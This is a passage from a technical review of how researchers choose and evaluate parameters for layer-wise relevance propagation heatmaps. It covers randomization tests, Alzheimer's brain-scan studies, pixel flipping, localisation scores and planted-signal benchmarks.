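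Their other explanation is that heatmaps should stay partly the same when only the upper layers change. If the unchanged lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, so a faithful heatmap will leave the lake blank both before and after the change. Strong activations also tend to remain important. Binder and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that, with random weights, a group of weak activations contributes more to a neuron than a group of strong ones. For two groups of equal size and a tenfold difference in strength, the bound is about 3%.

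Shortcut connections preserve even more of the original heatmap. Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer in a ResNet-34 and found that the logits still correlated with the original ones. The relevance that passed through the randomized weights changed a lot, but the LRP heatmap barely changed because most of the relevance had passed through the shortcut around that layer.

They do not dispute that an explanation should depend on the network's weights. They conclude that a randomization test can show whether a heatmap changes at all, but the size of the change should not decide which method is better. This is a sound objection to ranking LRP-0 above a smoother rule for its lower SSIM.

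The argument from Binder and colleagues is a much weaker defence of using α1β0 in every layer, because the LRP heatmaps they show are composites that use LRP-0 or the ε-rule in the fully connected layers. The covering test also may not detect class insensitivity. Sixt and colleagues point out that standard image collections mostly show one kind of object per photograph, so a heatmap that marks the object for every class will also mark it for the correct class.

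### Attempts to repair the test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to correct these faults. They randomized the layers from the bottom up, which destroys the features that top-down randomization leaves intact. To reduce noise, they averaged the heatmaps of 50 slightly altered copies of each image before comparing them. In a separate test, they replaced SSIM with a measure of how much more disordered a heatmap becomes when the whole network is randomized.

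Heatmaps from α1β0 in every layer had seemed almost unaffected by top-down randomization, but they changed more when the randomization started at the bottom. Every method's heatmaps changed to some degree, so every method passed the yes-or-no version of the test. The methods' rankings differed greatly between the original test and the one based on disorder, and no method was best on every network. In some settings, random heatmaps still ranked above those from the ε-rule, though by small margins. These results support Binder and colleagues' advice against using such rankings to choose a method.

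The averaging made the gradient-based methods look worse and hardly affected α1β0, as expected. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes accounted for roughly a tenth of the gap.

The bottom-up result is consistent with Sixt and colleagues' argument. The shared pattern c comes from the lower layers, so an α1β0 heatmap should change when those layers do. They object that it hardly depends on the upper layers, where the network distinguishes between classes. Hedström and colleagues also found that accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs with 1,000 classes, dropped to chance after they randomized a single layer, whether they started at the top or the bottom. With random weights in the last layer, the network can no longer classify the photograph, yet the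 α1β0 heatmap stays almost the same. The reasons Binder and colleagues give justify some similarity, but it is hard to see how those reasons could justify heatmaps that are nearly identical.

The dispute does not affect the theorem or the cosine similarity measurements, because they involve neither random weights nor SSIM. The random-logit test uses SSIM, so noise may have exaggerated how strongly LRP-0 responds to the class. But noise cannot explain why two α1β0 heatmaps for different classes are nearly identical. Even a faithful method would not give completely different heatmaps for two classes, because the classes may share relevant features and blank areas can be irrelevant to both.

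### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the original test despite the criticism. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, randomizes an image classifier from its deepest layers towards the input and compares the heatmaps by absolute correlation, which discards any change of sign.

Gibaru and Nyiri have since compared LRP rules on VGG-16 and report that the rules differ in how much their heatmaps depend on the class being explained. This is consistent with the 2020 random-logit test, but both results come from VGG-16, which is an old network.

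How much this insensitivity to the predicted class matters depends on what the heatmap is used for. Sixt and colleagues give the example of a network that detects Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local, low-level features may be enough to predict the disease and the scans contain little conflicting evidence. An α1β0 heatmap could still show where those features are. But it is a poor choice for finding out why a network preferred one class to another, because the heatmap for the rejected class may look the same.

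## Choosing parameters by looking at the heatmaps

Researchers often justify their LRP parameters in a single sentence. Some say the heatmaps look good, while others cite a rule of thumb, their own success with the setting, or an earlier paper that used it. These reasons are usually based on someone's impression of a heatmap.

### Reasons given in published papers

In 2015, Montavon and colleagues noted that users commonly chose parameters by how the heatmaps looked. In 2016, Samek and colleagues recommended α2β1, saying that it produced "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps" and worked well on many networks.

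Researchers had different ideas of what a good heatmap looks like. Montavon and colleagues treated the sparseness of α2β1 heatmaps on GoogleNet as a fault of the setting. Samek and colleagues, a group with mostly the same members, also got sparse GoogleNet heatmaps, concentrated on animals' faces, but took the sparseness as a sign that GoogleNet had learned to focus on the relevant information better than the older CaffeNet. Either the rule or the network can make a heatmap sparse, and comparing the two networks under a second rule helps to separate these causes. With α1β0 in most layers, the two networks' heatmaps looked very similar, so α2β1 probably caused at least part of the difference.

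LRP's developers later turned such experience into rules of thumb. *A Visual Designer of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation Models* (Huang, Jamonnak and colleagues, 2021) quotes two of them. The first is to replace α1β0 with α2β1 if "the heatmaps are too diffuse", and the second is to consider a larger set of rules if both settings are "unsatisfactory". Users have to judge for themselves whether a heatmap is too diffuse. For the larger set, the full advice adds a numerical criterion called pixel flipping, which removes inputs in order of relevance and records how fast the output falls.

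Rules of thumb can also conflict. Huang and colleagues say that raising α and β together can bring out "small but important features". Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, warn that a higher β may weaken small structures. In Huang and colleagues' own example, a photograph of a glass of wine, α3β2 removed small details that α2β1 had kept. Both pieces of advice can be right, because a higher β strengthens inputs that only excite neurons and weakens inputs that also inhibit some. Users cannot tell from a feature's size whether a higher β will strengthen or weaken it.

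In *Patch individual filter layers in CNNs to harness the spatial homogeneity*, Eitel, Albrecht and colleagues (2021) used β = 4 for networks that classify brain scans, "which we found to work well in practice". Their description of the method gives no other reason. This setting is drastic because the relevance passed on by a neuron with both positive and negative contributions adds up, ignoring signs, to nine times what it receives. Three of the five researchers had also worked on the 2019 study by Böhle and colleagues, who preferred β = 0 for scans from one of the same databases. Each value may have suited its networks, but readers cannot tell what "work well" meant. The 2021 paper's main results concern training speed and accuracy, which do not depend on β.

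Dyrba, Hanzig and colleagues (2021), in *Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps*, used α1β0 for another network that detects Alzheimer's disease because Böhle and colleagues and an earlier study of their own had proposed it. An advantage of following precedent is that it fixes the setting before anyone sees the new heatmaps. However, Dyrba and colleagues applied α1β0 only in the convolutional layers and used an ε-rule with ε = 10⁻¹⁰ in the fully connected ones, while Böhle and colleagues describe a single rule. If Dyrba and colleagues used the usual ε-rule, which keeps negative contributions, the two studies treated evidence near the output differently.

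### Trial and error with VisLRPDesigner

Huang and colleagues wrote VisLRPDesigner, a program for people who choose LRP settings by trial and error. They saw no obvious way to define a "best" setting, because the preferred one depends on the image and on the user's goal. For example, someone looking for a dog's eyes and ears needs different settings from someone looking for its body shape.

A single formula with ten adjustable numbers covers LRP-0, the ε-rule, the γ-rule, the αβ-rule and several others. The program lets users split a network into segments, choose a rule for each and adjust its parameters with sliders. It shows the heatmap after each segment and can display the results of several settings side by side.

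In one example, Huang and colleagues tried several settings on a photograph of a barn by a lake with horses, which VGG-16 partly mistook for oxen. They compared the heatmaps for the classes "barn" and "ox":

| Rules, from the lowest layers to the highest | Huang and colleagues' judgement |
|---|---|
| γ-rule in layers 1–10, LRP-0 in layers 11–38 | No meaningful explanation of either class |
| γ-rule in layers 1–30, LRP-0 in layers 31–38 | Barn highlighted for "barn", horses for "ox" |
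| γ-rule, ε-rule, γ-rule | Barn and horses both linked to both classes |
| γ-rule, ε-rule, LRP-0 | Each class linked to its own object, with negative relevance on the other |

They rejected the first setting because its heatmaps made no sense to them, which is a judgement of plausibility. Their objection to the third setting depends less on their expectations, because anyone can see that two heatmaps mark the same objects for different classes.

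VisLRPDesigner also allows a more direct test, in which users paint over part of the image to set those pixels to zero and the program reruns the network. After Huang and colleagues removed the horses, the top class was "boathouse". After they removed the barn instead, the top classes were "water buffalo" and "ox". This fits the fourth setting, which had given the barn negative relevance for "ox", and counts against the third. The test covers only one photograph, but it relies on the network's behaviour rather than the look of the heatmap.

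Eight people evaluated the program, four of them doctoral students new to LRP and four of them researchers who had published on it. The students looked for settings that clearly showed the features behind a prediction, and the researchers tried to design a setting that gave better results than the popular ones. They then rated each function from 0 to 9, and the mean ratings were 8 or higher. (One printed mean, 9.8, is higher than the scale allows.)

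These ratings concern usability. The study did not test whether the participants' preferred settings were faithful, or whether different participants would have chosen the same ones. To test faithfulness, researchers could ask people to choose settings by eye for networks trained on a task with known correct scores, such as the squares and circles task, and compare the chosen heatmaps with those scores.

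### An argument for β = 0 in brain scans

Böhle and colleagues argued for their setting in more detail and tested it against four others. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of healthy people. The data were 969 magnetic resonance images from 193 patients and 151 healthy people, all aligned to the same template. The network had four convolutional layers, each followed by pooling, and two fully connected layers. It correctly classified 88% of 172 test scans, which came from 30 patients and 30 healthy people, none of whose scans were used in training. The researchers computed an LRP heatmap of the Alzheimer's disease score for every test scan.

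Böhle and colleagues argued for β = 0 because they worried that a higher β would hide the small areas that early Alzheimer's disease can affect. Healthy-looking tissue can lower the network's Alzheimer's score, and neurons in the higher layers respond to large, overlapping regions of the brain. With β above zero, diseased tissue can therefore lose relevance just because it lies close to healthy tissue.

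For example, suppose that neuron D responds to diseased tissue, neuron H responds to healthy tissue, and the score is D − H. D receives contributions of 1.5 each from voxels (three-dimensional pixels) v₁ and v₂, and H receives 0.5 each from v₂ and v₃, so D is 3, H is 1 and the score is 2. For α2β1, the table uses the repaired version, which conserves relevance at neurons without negative contributions.

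| Calculation | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the score when the voxel is deleted | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| LRP-0 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| α1β0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| α2β1, repaired | 2 | 1 | −1 |

Under α2β1, v₂ has only half the relevance of v₁ because it also feeds H. Böhle and colleagues wanted to avoid this effect, and with β = 0 the two voxels have equal relevance. But deleting v₂ lowers the score only two-thirds as much as deleting v₁, so healthy tissue does have some influence, which α1β0 ignores and α2β1 exaggerates.

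β = 0 is therefore a reasonable choice for finding where the network detected signs of disease, but less suitable for measuring how much each place raised the score. Böhle and colleagues also expected it to highlight all positive contributions. In a deep network, however, it can miss support that works by suppressing a rival class.

### What changed when β increased

Böhle and colleagues made heatmaps with β set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They compared the average heatmaps by eye and found them similar, though sparser as β rose. They used β = 0 for most of the remaining analyses because they considered values near zero easier to interpret clinically.

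They also ranked brain regions by three measures of relevance. The first was the sum of all relevance in a region. The second, density, was this sum divided by the region's size, and the third, gain, was the sum divided by the average sum for the same region in healthy people. For each pair of β values, they counted how many regions appeared in both top tens. The overlap was largest for the sum and smaller for density. The ranking by gain was fairly unstable, especially between distant values of β.

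The stable ranking by sum is only weak evidence that β matters little. Large regions tend to have large sums, as Böhle and colleagues point out, and a heatmap with equal relevance everywhere would give the same ranking for every β.

Gain is unstable because it divides by a number that may be very small. Suppose that a region has a relevance of 0.3 in a patient and 0.2 in the average healthy person, which is a gain of 1.5. If a higher β reduces both values by 0.18, the gain rises to 0.12 / 0.02 = 6, even though the region's relevance in the patient has fallen. Böhle and colleagues suspect that low relevance in healthy people inflated the gain. With β = 0, gain was highest in parts of the temporal lobe, including the hippocampus and the amygdala, and they cited this as agreement with the medical literature. A different β could have noticeably changed which regions had the highest gain.

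Another of their findings is little help in choosing β. Healthy people's heatmaps contained little relevance for Alzheimer's disease, which they count in LRP's favour. Because relevance is conserved, a heatmap should sum to roughly the Alzheimer's score, and this score is low for anyone the network classifies as healthy. Even if LRP scattered the relevance at random over the brain, patients' heatmaps would contain more of it in total than healthy people's.

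### Hippocampal relevance and hippocampal volume

Alzheimer's disease shrinks the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory, and doctors use its volume as a sign of the disease. Böhle and colleagues checked whether the heatmaps of correctly classified patients showed more relevance in the hippocampus when it was smaller. A stronger negative correlation between volume and relevance means the heatmaps agree more closely with this sign.

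| β | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | −0.560 | −0.562 | −0.525 | −0.457 | −0.361 |

Böhle and colleagues read the decline as support for values of β near zero, although the correlation is marginally stronger at 0.25 than at zero. The test set included only 30 patients. If they are independent, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −0.56 runs from about −0.77 to −0.25, which covers all five correlations. Because the correlations come from the same patients, the differences between them are more certain than this interval suggests, but the paper reports no test of those differences.

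The correlation may also partly reflect the score being explained. Suppose that patients with smaller hippocampi get higher Alzheimer's scores, and that a rule always assigns 5% of the score to the hippocampus, however the network computed that score. Hippocampal relevance would still rise as volume fell. The correlation between volume and the score itself, which is the same for every β, would be a useful baseline, but Böhle and colleagues do not report it.

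Dyrba and colleagues made a comparison close to this baseline. They trained their network on 663 scans and tested it on three other samples. In one of these, a German sample of 474 people, hippocampal volume correlated with relevance in the hippocampus (−0.87) and in the whole brain (−0.62). If relevance is conserved, the whole-brain total should follow the network's score, so much of the agreement could arise without precise localisation. But the stronger correlation for the hippocampus suggests that the heatmaps also contain information about location.

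They also trained ten versions of the network on different parts of the training data. With the same LRP rule, the correlation between hippocampal relevance and volume ranged from −0.88 to −0.44, a wider range than Böhle and colleagues found by changing β. A weak correlation could therefore mean that a network relies less on the hippocampus, even if the LRP setting is fine. The versions with stronger correlations also tended to be better at recognising mild cognitive impairment, an early stage of memory loss, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059).

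### Agreement with medical knowledge

These correlations show that hippocampal relevance varies with a known sign of the disease. They are evidence of faithfulness only if the network uses that sign, and a plausible heatmap does not prove that it does.

The brain's ventricles, for example, are fluid-filled spaces that enlarge as the surrounding tissue shrinks. If a network relied only on the ventricles, its scores would still tend to be higher for patients with small hippocampi, because enlarged ventricles and small hippocampi both accompany the disease. A faithful heatmap would mark the ventricles and leave the hippocampus blank. A researcher who chose β by correlation with hippocampal volume would reject this heatmap in favour of one that wrongly spread relevance into the hippocampus.

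Böhle and colleagues acknowledge that no ground truth exists, but defend the use of medical knowledge on the grounds that a better classifier is more likely to use meaningful patterns. Results from Dyrba and colleagues make this plausible for the hippocampus. In the German sample, hippocampal volume alone distinguished dementia patients from healthy people almost as well as the network did (0.943 compared with 0.953, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A well-trained network would probably learn such a useful feature. But the argument gives no reason to choose one β over another, because β changes only the heatmap, not the network's accuracy.

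Medical knowledge also rules out few heatmaps, because it links many brain regions to Alzheimer's disease. Böhle and colleagues list the hippocampus, the amygdala, nearby parts of the temporal lobe, and frontal and parietal areas as regions known to be important in the disease. They picked two confidently classified patients whose heatmaps differed most. One heatmap had relevance mainly in the temporal lobe, and the other had much of it in frontal areas. They suggest such differences might correspond to subtypes of the disease, and that relevance in unexpected places might reveal unknown signs of it. Each interpretation is reasonable, but if relevance in expected regions is treated as confirmation and relevance elsewhere as a possible discovery, hardly any heatmap counts as evidence against the parameter setting that produced it.

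A stronger test is to change the scan and observe how the network responds. Böhle and colleagues propose removing important regions and retraining the classifier. This would show whether the remaining regions contain enough information for a diagnosis, but it would not show which regions the original network had used, because the retrained classifier would be a different network.

Dyrba and colleagues tested their network without retraining it. They took one healthy person's scan, halved the tissue intensity inside a cube with 30 mm sides to imitate shrinkage, and moved the cube across the brain. Simulated damage in the regions that the LRP heatmaps had highlighted raised the predicted probability of disease. This result supports the heatmaps without relying on what doctors expect. It does not show which β to choose, because they did not compare several LRP settings with the result.

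### When the expected result decides the setting

If researchers choose a setting because it highlights the hippocampus, they cannot then use that highlighting as evidence that the network relies on the hippocampus.

Suppose that a fixed setting highlights the hippocampus with a probability of 0.9 if the network uses it and 0.3 if it does not. A highlighted hippocampus is then three times as likely in the first case, so someone who began with even odds should now be 75% sure that the network uses it. If the researcher instead tries five settings and keeps one that highlights the hippocampus, the probability of finding one is

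1 − 0.1⁵ ≈ 1.00 if the network uses the hippocampus, and

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83 if it does not.

The same highlighted hippocampus is now only 1.2 times as likely in the first case, and the researcher should be about 55% sure. This calculation assumes the five heatmaps are independent. Heatmaps for neighbouring values of β resemble each other, so the evidence would weaken less in practice, but it weakens more as researchers try more varied rules.

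Böhle and colleagues avoided the worst form of this problem, because they had a separate argument for β = 0 and published the correlations for all five values. But they concluded from these correlations both that values of β near zero are better and that LRP had at least partly succeeded in locating relevance in a meaningful way. The correlation with volume is independent support for the resulting heatmaps only if β is chosen without it, for example on the basis of their argument about neighbouring healthy tissue.

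This problem can carry over to later studies that reuse the same parameters. Dyrba and colleagues chose β = 0 partly because Böhle and colleagues had used it, then validated their heatmaps by correlating hippocampal relevance with hippocampal volume. They also trained their network on scans from the same research programme as the earlier study. Their result is new evidence about their network, but it is weaker evidence for the LRP setting than it appears, because the earlier study had already favoured β = 0 for doing well on the same measure. The test with simulated damage does not have this weakness.

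### Colour scales and thresholds

Even with all LRP parameters fixed, a heatmap's appearance depends on how the software turns scores into colours. In the earlier example of two neurons that share three inputs, α1β0 gave the inputs scores of 4.8, 1.6 and 1.6. On a colour scale that starts at zero, all three are visible. On a scale that starts at 1.6, only the first is visible, and the heatmap looks much like the one for α2β1, which gave scores of 9.6, −0.8 and −0.8. Anyone who finds an α1β0 heatmap too diffuse can therefore sharpen it by changing the colour scale, without changing β.

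Lowering the upper limit has the opposite effect. With scores of 10, 2 and −2, a colour scale from −10 to 10 shows one strong spot and two faint ones. If the scale runs only from −2 to 2 and larger scores get the same colour as 2, all three spots look equally strong.

Böhle and colleagues set their limits at percentiles of the patients' average heatmap. In the average heatmaps, they drew everything below the 50th percentile in black and everything above the 99.5th in white. For individual patients, they raised the lower limit to the 90th percentile, which left only the strongest relevance visible. If at least half of the voxels in the patients' average heatmap score zero or more, this scale makes all negative relevance in the average heatmaps black. Readers then see sparser heatmaps at β = 0.5 and β = 1, but not the evidence against the disease that these settings add.

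Using the patients' scale for healthy people was sensible because it preserved the difference in relevance strength between the groups. If each heatmap were scaled to its own largest score, a healthy person's weak relevance could look as intense as a patient's.

Dyrba and colleagues built an interactive viewer in which one slider sets the lowest relevance to display and another hides clusters of voxels below a chosen size to reduce visual noise. A clean picture in this viewer is therefore not evidence of a stable LRP rule, because the program may have removed the same speckle that led researchers to prefer α1β0 to LRP-0.

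### What people can judge by eye

People can recognise some faults in a heatmap without knowing which inputs the network uses. Montavon and colleagues enlarged part of the heatmap for a photograph of a volcano and saw a grid with the same spacing as the steps in which the network's first-layer filters move across the image, four pixels for CaffeNet and two for GoogleNet. The grid therefore reflects the network's design rather than the content of the photograph. Users can also see whether all the values in a heatmap have the same sign, and whether the heatmap stays the same when they choose another class to explain.

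They can also judge legibility. Even a faithful heatmap is of little use to doctors who cannot make out which part of the brain it marks. Legibility is a good basis for choosing between settings that have done equally well in other tests, though it is often better to try changing the colour scale first.

Other oddities could come from either the rule or the network itself. In the task with two handwritten digits side by side, Montavon and colleagues noticed that some LRP settings left relevance on the digit that should not have mattered, or put negative relevance on the black background, and they called both effects artefacts. But the network may respond to a digit that its designers consider irrelevant, and it may use empty space, as in the earlier example of the handwritten 3. A user can check the first possibility by erasing the distracting digit and rerunning the network. If the output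 changes, the relevance on that digit may be correct.

Medical experts can help in a similar way. Böhle and colleagues point out that heatmaps can help reveal whether a classifier has picked up noise or imaging artefacts, and a radiologist is well placed to spot relevance on something that cannot be a sign of disease. The next step should be to alter that part of the scan and see whether the prediction changes. If the radiologist instead adjusts β until the relevance moves to the hippocampus, the heatmap will look right, but the network may still be using the artefact.

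## Choosing parameters by scoring the heatmaps

Researchers can compute a score for each LRP setting and keep the best-scoring one, instead of judging heatmaps by eye. Anyone who repeats the calculation should get about the same number, and a program can average it over thousands of images. But every score relies on an assumption in place of the missing correct heatmap. If that assumption is wrong, the best-scoring setting may be a poor choice.

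### Pixel flipping

The assumption behind pixel flipping is that damage to the most relevant parts of an image should lower the network's output the most. Bach and colleagues applied the idea to binary images, where they switched single pixels from one state to the other. In 2015, Samek and colleagues extended it to colour photographs with the following procedure:

1. Compute a heatmap for the predicted class and rank the image's 9 by 9 pixel squares by relevance.
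2. Replace every pixel in the top-ranked square with a random value and record the new output.
3. Do the same with the next square, and continue until 100 squares (15.7% of the image) are gone.

The score is called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). It averages the fall in the output over all steps:

AOPC = ( Σₖ [ f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ] ) / (L + 1)

Here f(x⁽⁰⁾) is the output for the intact image, f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) is the output after k replacements, and the sum runs from k = 0 to the last step, L. Averaging the result over all images gives the score for the setting. A high AOPC means that the heatmap gave high ranks to the squares the network depends on.

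The score uses only the order of the squares. In the earlier two-input network, where the output is A − B with A = x₁ + 3x₂ and B = 2x₁, LRP-0 assigns relevances of −1 and 3 to x₁ and x₂, and α1β0 assigns 0.5 and 1.5. Both rules rank x₂ first, so they get the same AOPC, even though α1β0 shows x₁ as supporting the output when x₁ opposes it. Now suppose a third input, x₃ = 1, adds 0.4 directly to the output. The table shows what happens when we set the inputs to zero in order of relevance.

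| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Output at each step | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | −1 | 3 | 0.4 | 2.4, −0.6, −1, 0 | 2.2 |
| α1β0 | 0.55 | 1.64 | 0.22 | 2.4, −0.6, 0.4, 0 | 1.85 |

α1β0 now loses, because it ranks x₁ above x₃ and the output rises when x₁ disappears. Pixel flipping can therefore detect a wrong sign, but only if the error moves an opposing input ahead of a supporting one.

Samek and colleagues tested 5,040 images from each of three photograph collections. The ε-rule scored slightly better than α2β1. The researchers had taken both settings from earlier work without tuning them, and expected the two rules to perform about equally well after tuning. The test also revealed little about negative relevance, because squares with negative scores come last in the ranking and the procedure stops after 15.7% of the image. A researcher could examine negative relevance directly by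 starting with the most negative squares and checking whether the output rises.

### What to put in place of the removed pixels

Pixel flipping requires replacement values for the removed pixels. Samek and colleagues used random values because they wanted to count a region as relevant only if arbitrary changes to it lower the output. Other researchers use black, the average colour or a blurred copy of the region.

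The choice of replacement colour can favour one LRP rule over another. If the replacement is black, removing a black cat changes nothing, so a heatmap that correctly marks the cat scores badly. Using the average colour can favour LRP-0. Preprocessing often subtracts the average from every pixel, so the average colour becomes zero. In a linear model, setting an input to zero lowers the output by exactly that input's LRP-0 relevance, so LRP-0 gives the best possible ranking by construction. Deep networks are not linear, but this bias may partly remain.

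All these replacements also produce images unlike those the network learned from. The network may give a photograph with squares of coloured noise a lower score because of the noise itself, even if the squares covered nothing important. Samek and colleagues saw a related effect when they applied a classifier trained on one collection of scenes to photographs from another. Heatmaps based on the size of the gradient scored worse than a random ranking, which the researchers attributed to the unfamiliar photographs. They reported all scores relative to a random ranking, which removes the average effect of the noise but not effects that depend on where it lands.

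One remedy is to remove the top-ranked regions from the training images as well, train a new network on the altered images, and measure how much accuracy it loses. The altered test images then resemble the images the network was trained on. But the new network may work differently from the old one. The retraining test that Böhle and colleagues proposed for brain scans had the same problem.

Removing what a heatmap marks and retraining the network tests whether the heatmap marks all the information about the class in the data. It cannot show which part of that information the original network used. For the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag, a correct heatmap marks the tag. When the researcher removes the tag and retrains, the new network learns what horses look like and stays accurate, which suggests that the tag did not matter. If a wrong heatmap marks the horse and the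 researcher removes that instead, the new network can use the tag and also stays accurate.

### Boxes around objects

Kohlbrenner and colleagues scored heatmaps by localisation instead. They assumed that a good classifier recognises an object by looking at the object, so most of the relevance should fall inside a box that people have drawn around it. Their basic score is

μ = positive relevance inside the box / positive relevance in the whole image.

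A large box contains a lot of relevance by chance, so they also multiplied μ by the ratio of the image's area to the box's area. The result, μw, is 1 for a heatmap that spreads relevance evenly.

They first checked whether the networks relied on the objects. They replaced the pixels inside the boxes with average values from the training images, and separately did the same to the pixels outside. Covering the object lowered the logit more than covering the background, especially when the object was small. This shows that the networks relied mainly on the objects, but they may also have used the background, so even a faithful heatmap may have some relevance outside the box.

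The study used CaffeNet with about 10,000 Pascal VOC photographs and VGG-16 with 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The composites in the table follow the scheme described earlier and use the named rule in the convolutional layers. "Flat" means the first layer uses the flat rule.

| Setting | VOC, μw | VOC, μ | ImageNet, μw | ImageNet, μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite with α2β1 and flat | 2.716 | 0.532 | 1.902 | 0.714 |
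| Composite with α1β0 | 2.664 | 0.539 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| Composite with α1β0 and flat | 2.598 | 0.535 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| Composite with α2β1 | 2.475 | 0.504 | 1.797 | 0.693 |
| LRP-0 throughout | 2.128 | 0.480 | 1.347 | 0.632 |
| α2β1 throughout | 1.843 | 0.452 | 1.702 | 0.706 |
| α1β0 throughout | 1.486 | 0.403 | 1.609 | 0.699 |
| Even spread | 1.000 | 0.322 | 1.000 | 0.547 |

These figures come from the first version (2019). The revised version (2020) repeats them but mislabels the composite with α2β1 on ImageNet as plain α2β1.

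LRP-0 scores clearly higher than α1β0 on Pascal VOC and clearly lower on ImageNet. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute this to two weaknesses. LRP-0 is noisy, which matters more on VGG-16, the deeper network used for ImageNet. α1β0 is not class-sensitive, which matters more on Pascal VOC, where photographs often show several classes. But the two comparisons used different networks as well as different photographs, so we can't tell from the table how much each contributed.

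Kohlbrenner and colleagues conclude that using a composite matters more than tuning the parameters of a rule. This is true on Pascal VOC, where even the worst composite beats every uniform rule. It is less clear on ImageNet, where moving from α1β0 in every layer to the composite with α1β0 raises μw by 0.095, but changing β from 0 to 1 in every layer raises it by almost as much, 0.093. The best β also depends on the rule used in the first layer. On Pascal VOC, the composite with α1β0 beats the one with α2β1, but the one with α2β1 wins when both use the flat rule in that layer.

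The ranking also depends on how the scores are weighted. All four composites score higher than the uniform rules on ImageNet under μw, but α1β0 throughout scores higher than three of the four under μ. An extra 0.01 of μ adds 0.1 to μw for an object that fills a tenth of the image but only 0.0125 for one that fills four fifths, so small objects dominate the weighted average. Kohlbrenner and colleagues sensibly chose this weighting because small objects are harder to locate and all methods do well on large ones. But someone who wants every photograph to count equally could use the same data to argue for α1β0.

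### Why localisation scores miss negative relevance

The scores μ and μw include only positive relevance, so deleting all the negative relevance (blue) from a heatmap, or making it ten times stronger, would not change either score.

For the neuron with contributions of 3, 2 and −1, LRP-0, α1β0, α2β1, the ε-rule and the γ-rule all divide the positive relevance in the ratio 3 to 2. If the strongest input lies inside the box and the other two lie outside, μ is 0.6 under all these rules, even though the relevance of the inhibiting input ranges from 0 under α1β0 to −4 under α2β1. In a deeper network, β can affect μ indirectly through cancellation between neurons, but a high μ is still no evidence that the negative relevance in a heatmap has the right size or location.

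This limits the table's use in choosing β. Its results support using composites to find objects, especially small ones, but a user who wants to know what counted as evidence against a class needs another test.

### Questions about artificial scenes

The background of an ordinary photograph may help a network recognise an object. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) reduces this problem by using artificial scenes. CLEVR-XAI contains 10,000 images of simple objects that differ in shape, size, colour and material. A network receives an image and a question, such as "What colour is the small cube?", and chooses one of 28 answers. About 40,000 simple questions concern a property of one object, and another 100,000 involve relationships between objects. Masks mark the pixels of the objects needed for each answer.

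Two scores compare a heatmap with a mask. Relevance mass accuracy is the fraction of all relevance that falls inside the mask. Relevance rank accuracy is the fraction of the K most relevant pixels that fall inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask. In one comparison over all correctly answered questions, LRP had a mean rank accuracy of 0.72 and Excitation Backprop 0.69. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a neutral input to the actual one, had 0.53. For the subset with more than 1,000 pixels in the mask, LRP and Excitation Backprop tied at 0.73.

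The small gap between the top two methods is unsurprising because they are almost the same. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with LRP rules based on the original study, applying α1β0 to all linear layers and the zB-rule to the input layer. Excitation Backprop also uses α1β0, so the comparison mostly tests how the first layer is treated and provides little evidence about β.

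CLEVR-XAI scores can also hide negative relevance. Like the original study, Pahde and colleagues set negative values in a pixel's three colour channels to zero, then squared the positive ones and added them to get one score per pixel. Squaring favours heatmaps with a few strong pixels. If one pixel inside the mask has a relevance of 3 and one outside has 2, the mass accuracy is 0.6 without squaring and 0.69 with it. A pixel with channel scores of 3, −3 and 0 would be blank in an ordinary heatmap, where the channels cancel, but scores 9 here.

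The LRP heatmaps located the objects well, with a mass accuracy of up to 0.83 on simple questions. But they barely changed when Pahde and colleagues explained a random other answer, with a similarity of 1.0. Some similarity is reasonable, because the evidence for "red" and the evidence against "blue" both come from the cube, so both heatmaps should mark it. They should still differ in sign, which these scores ignore.

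The masks also mark where the answer is, but the network may have used other parts of the image. To find the one small cube, a network may have to rule out the other objects, and some relevance on them would then be correct. For simple questions, CLEVR-XAI therefore has a second mask that includes all objects. The geoscience benchmarks are a stricter test because they give the signed contribution of each input.

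### Signals planted in small graphs

*Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues, 2026) directly compares LRP rules on data with a planted signal. It uses graph neural networks, which take in a set of linked nodes and repeatedly combine each node's values with those of its neighbours. The nodes represent proteins, and each graph has only 8 to 12 of them. Most nodes in each graph contain weak random noise, and a few contain the signal that determines the class.

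The researchers planted four kinds of signal. A "needle" is a single node, a "hub" is a node and its neighbours, a "pathway" is a connected group of five nodes, and a "cascade" is a chain of five nodes along which the signal grows. For each task, they trained a network with three graph layers and applied four LRP rules to it. The table shows the average fraction of positive relevance that fell on the signal nodes.

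| Signal | αβ-rule | α1β0 | ε-rule | γ-rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Pathway | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Cascade | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Needle | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

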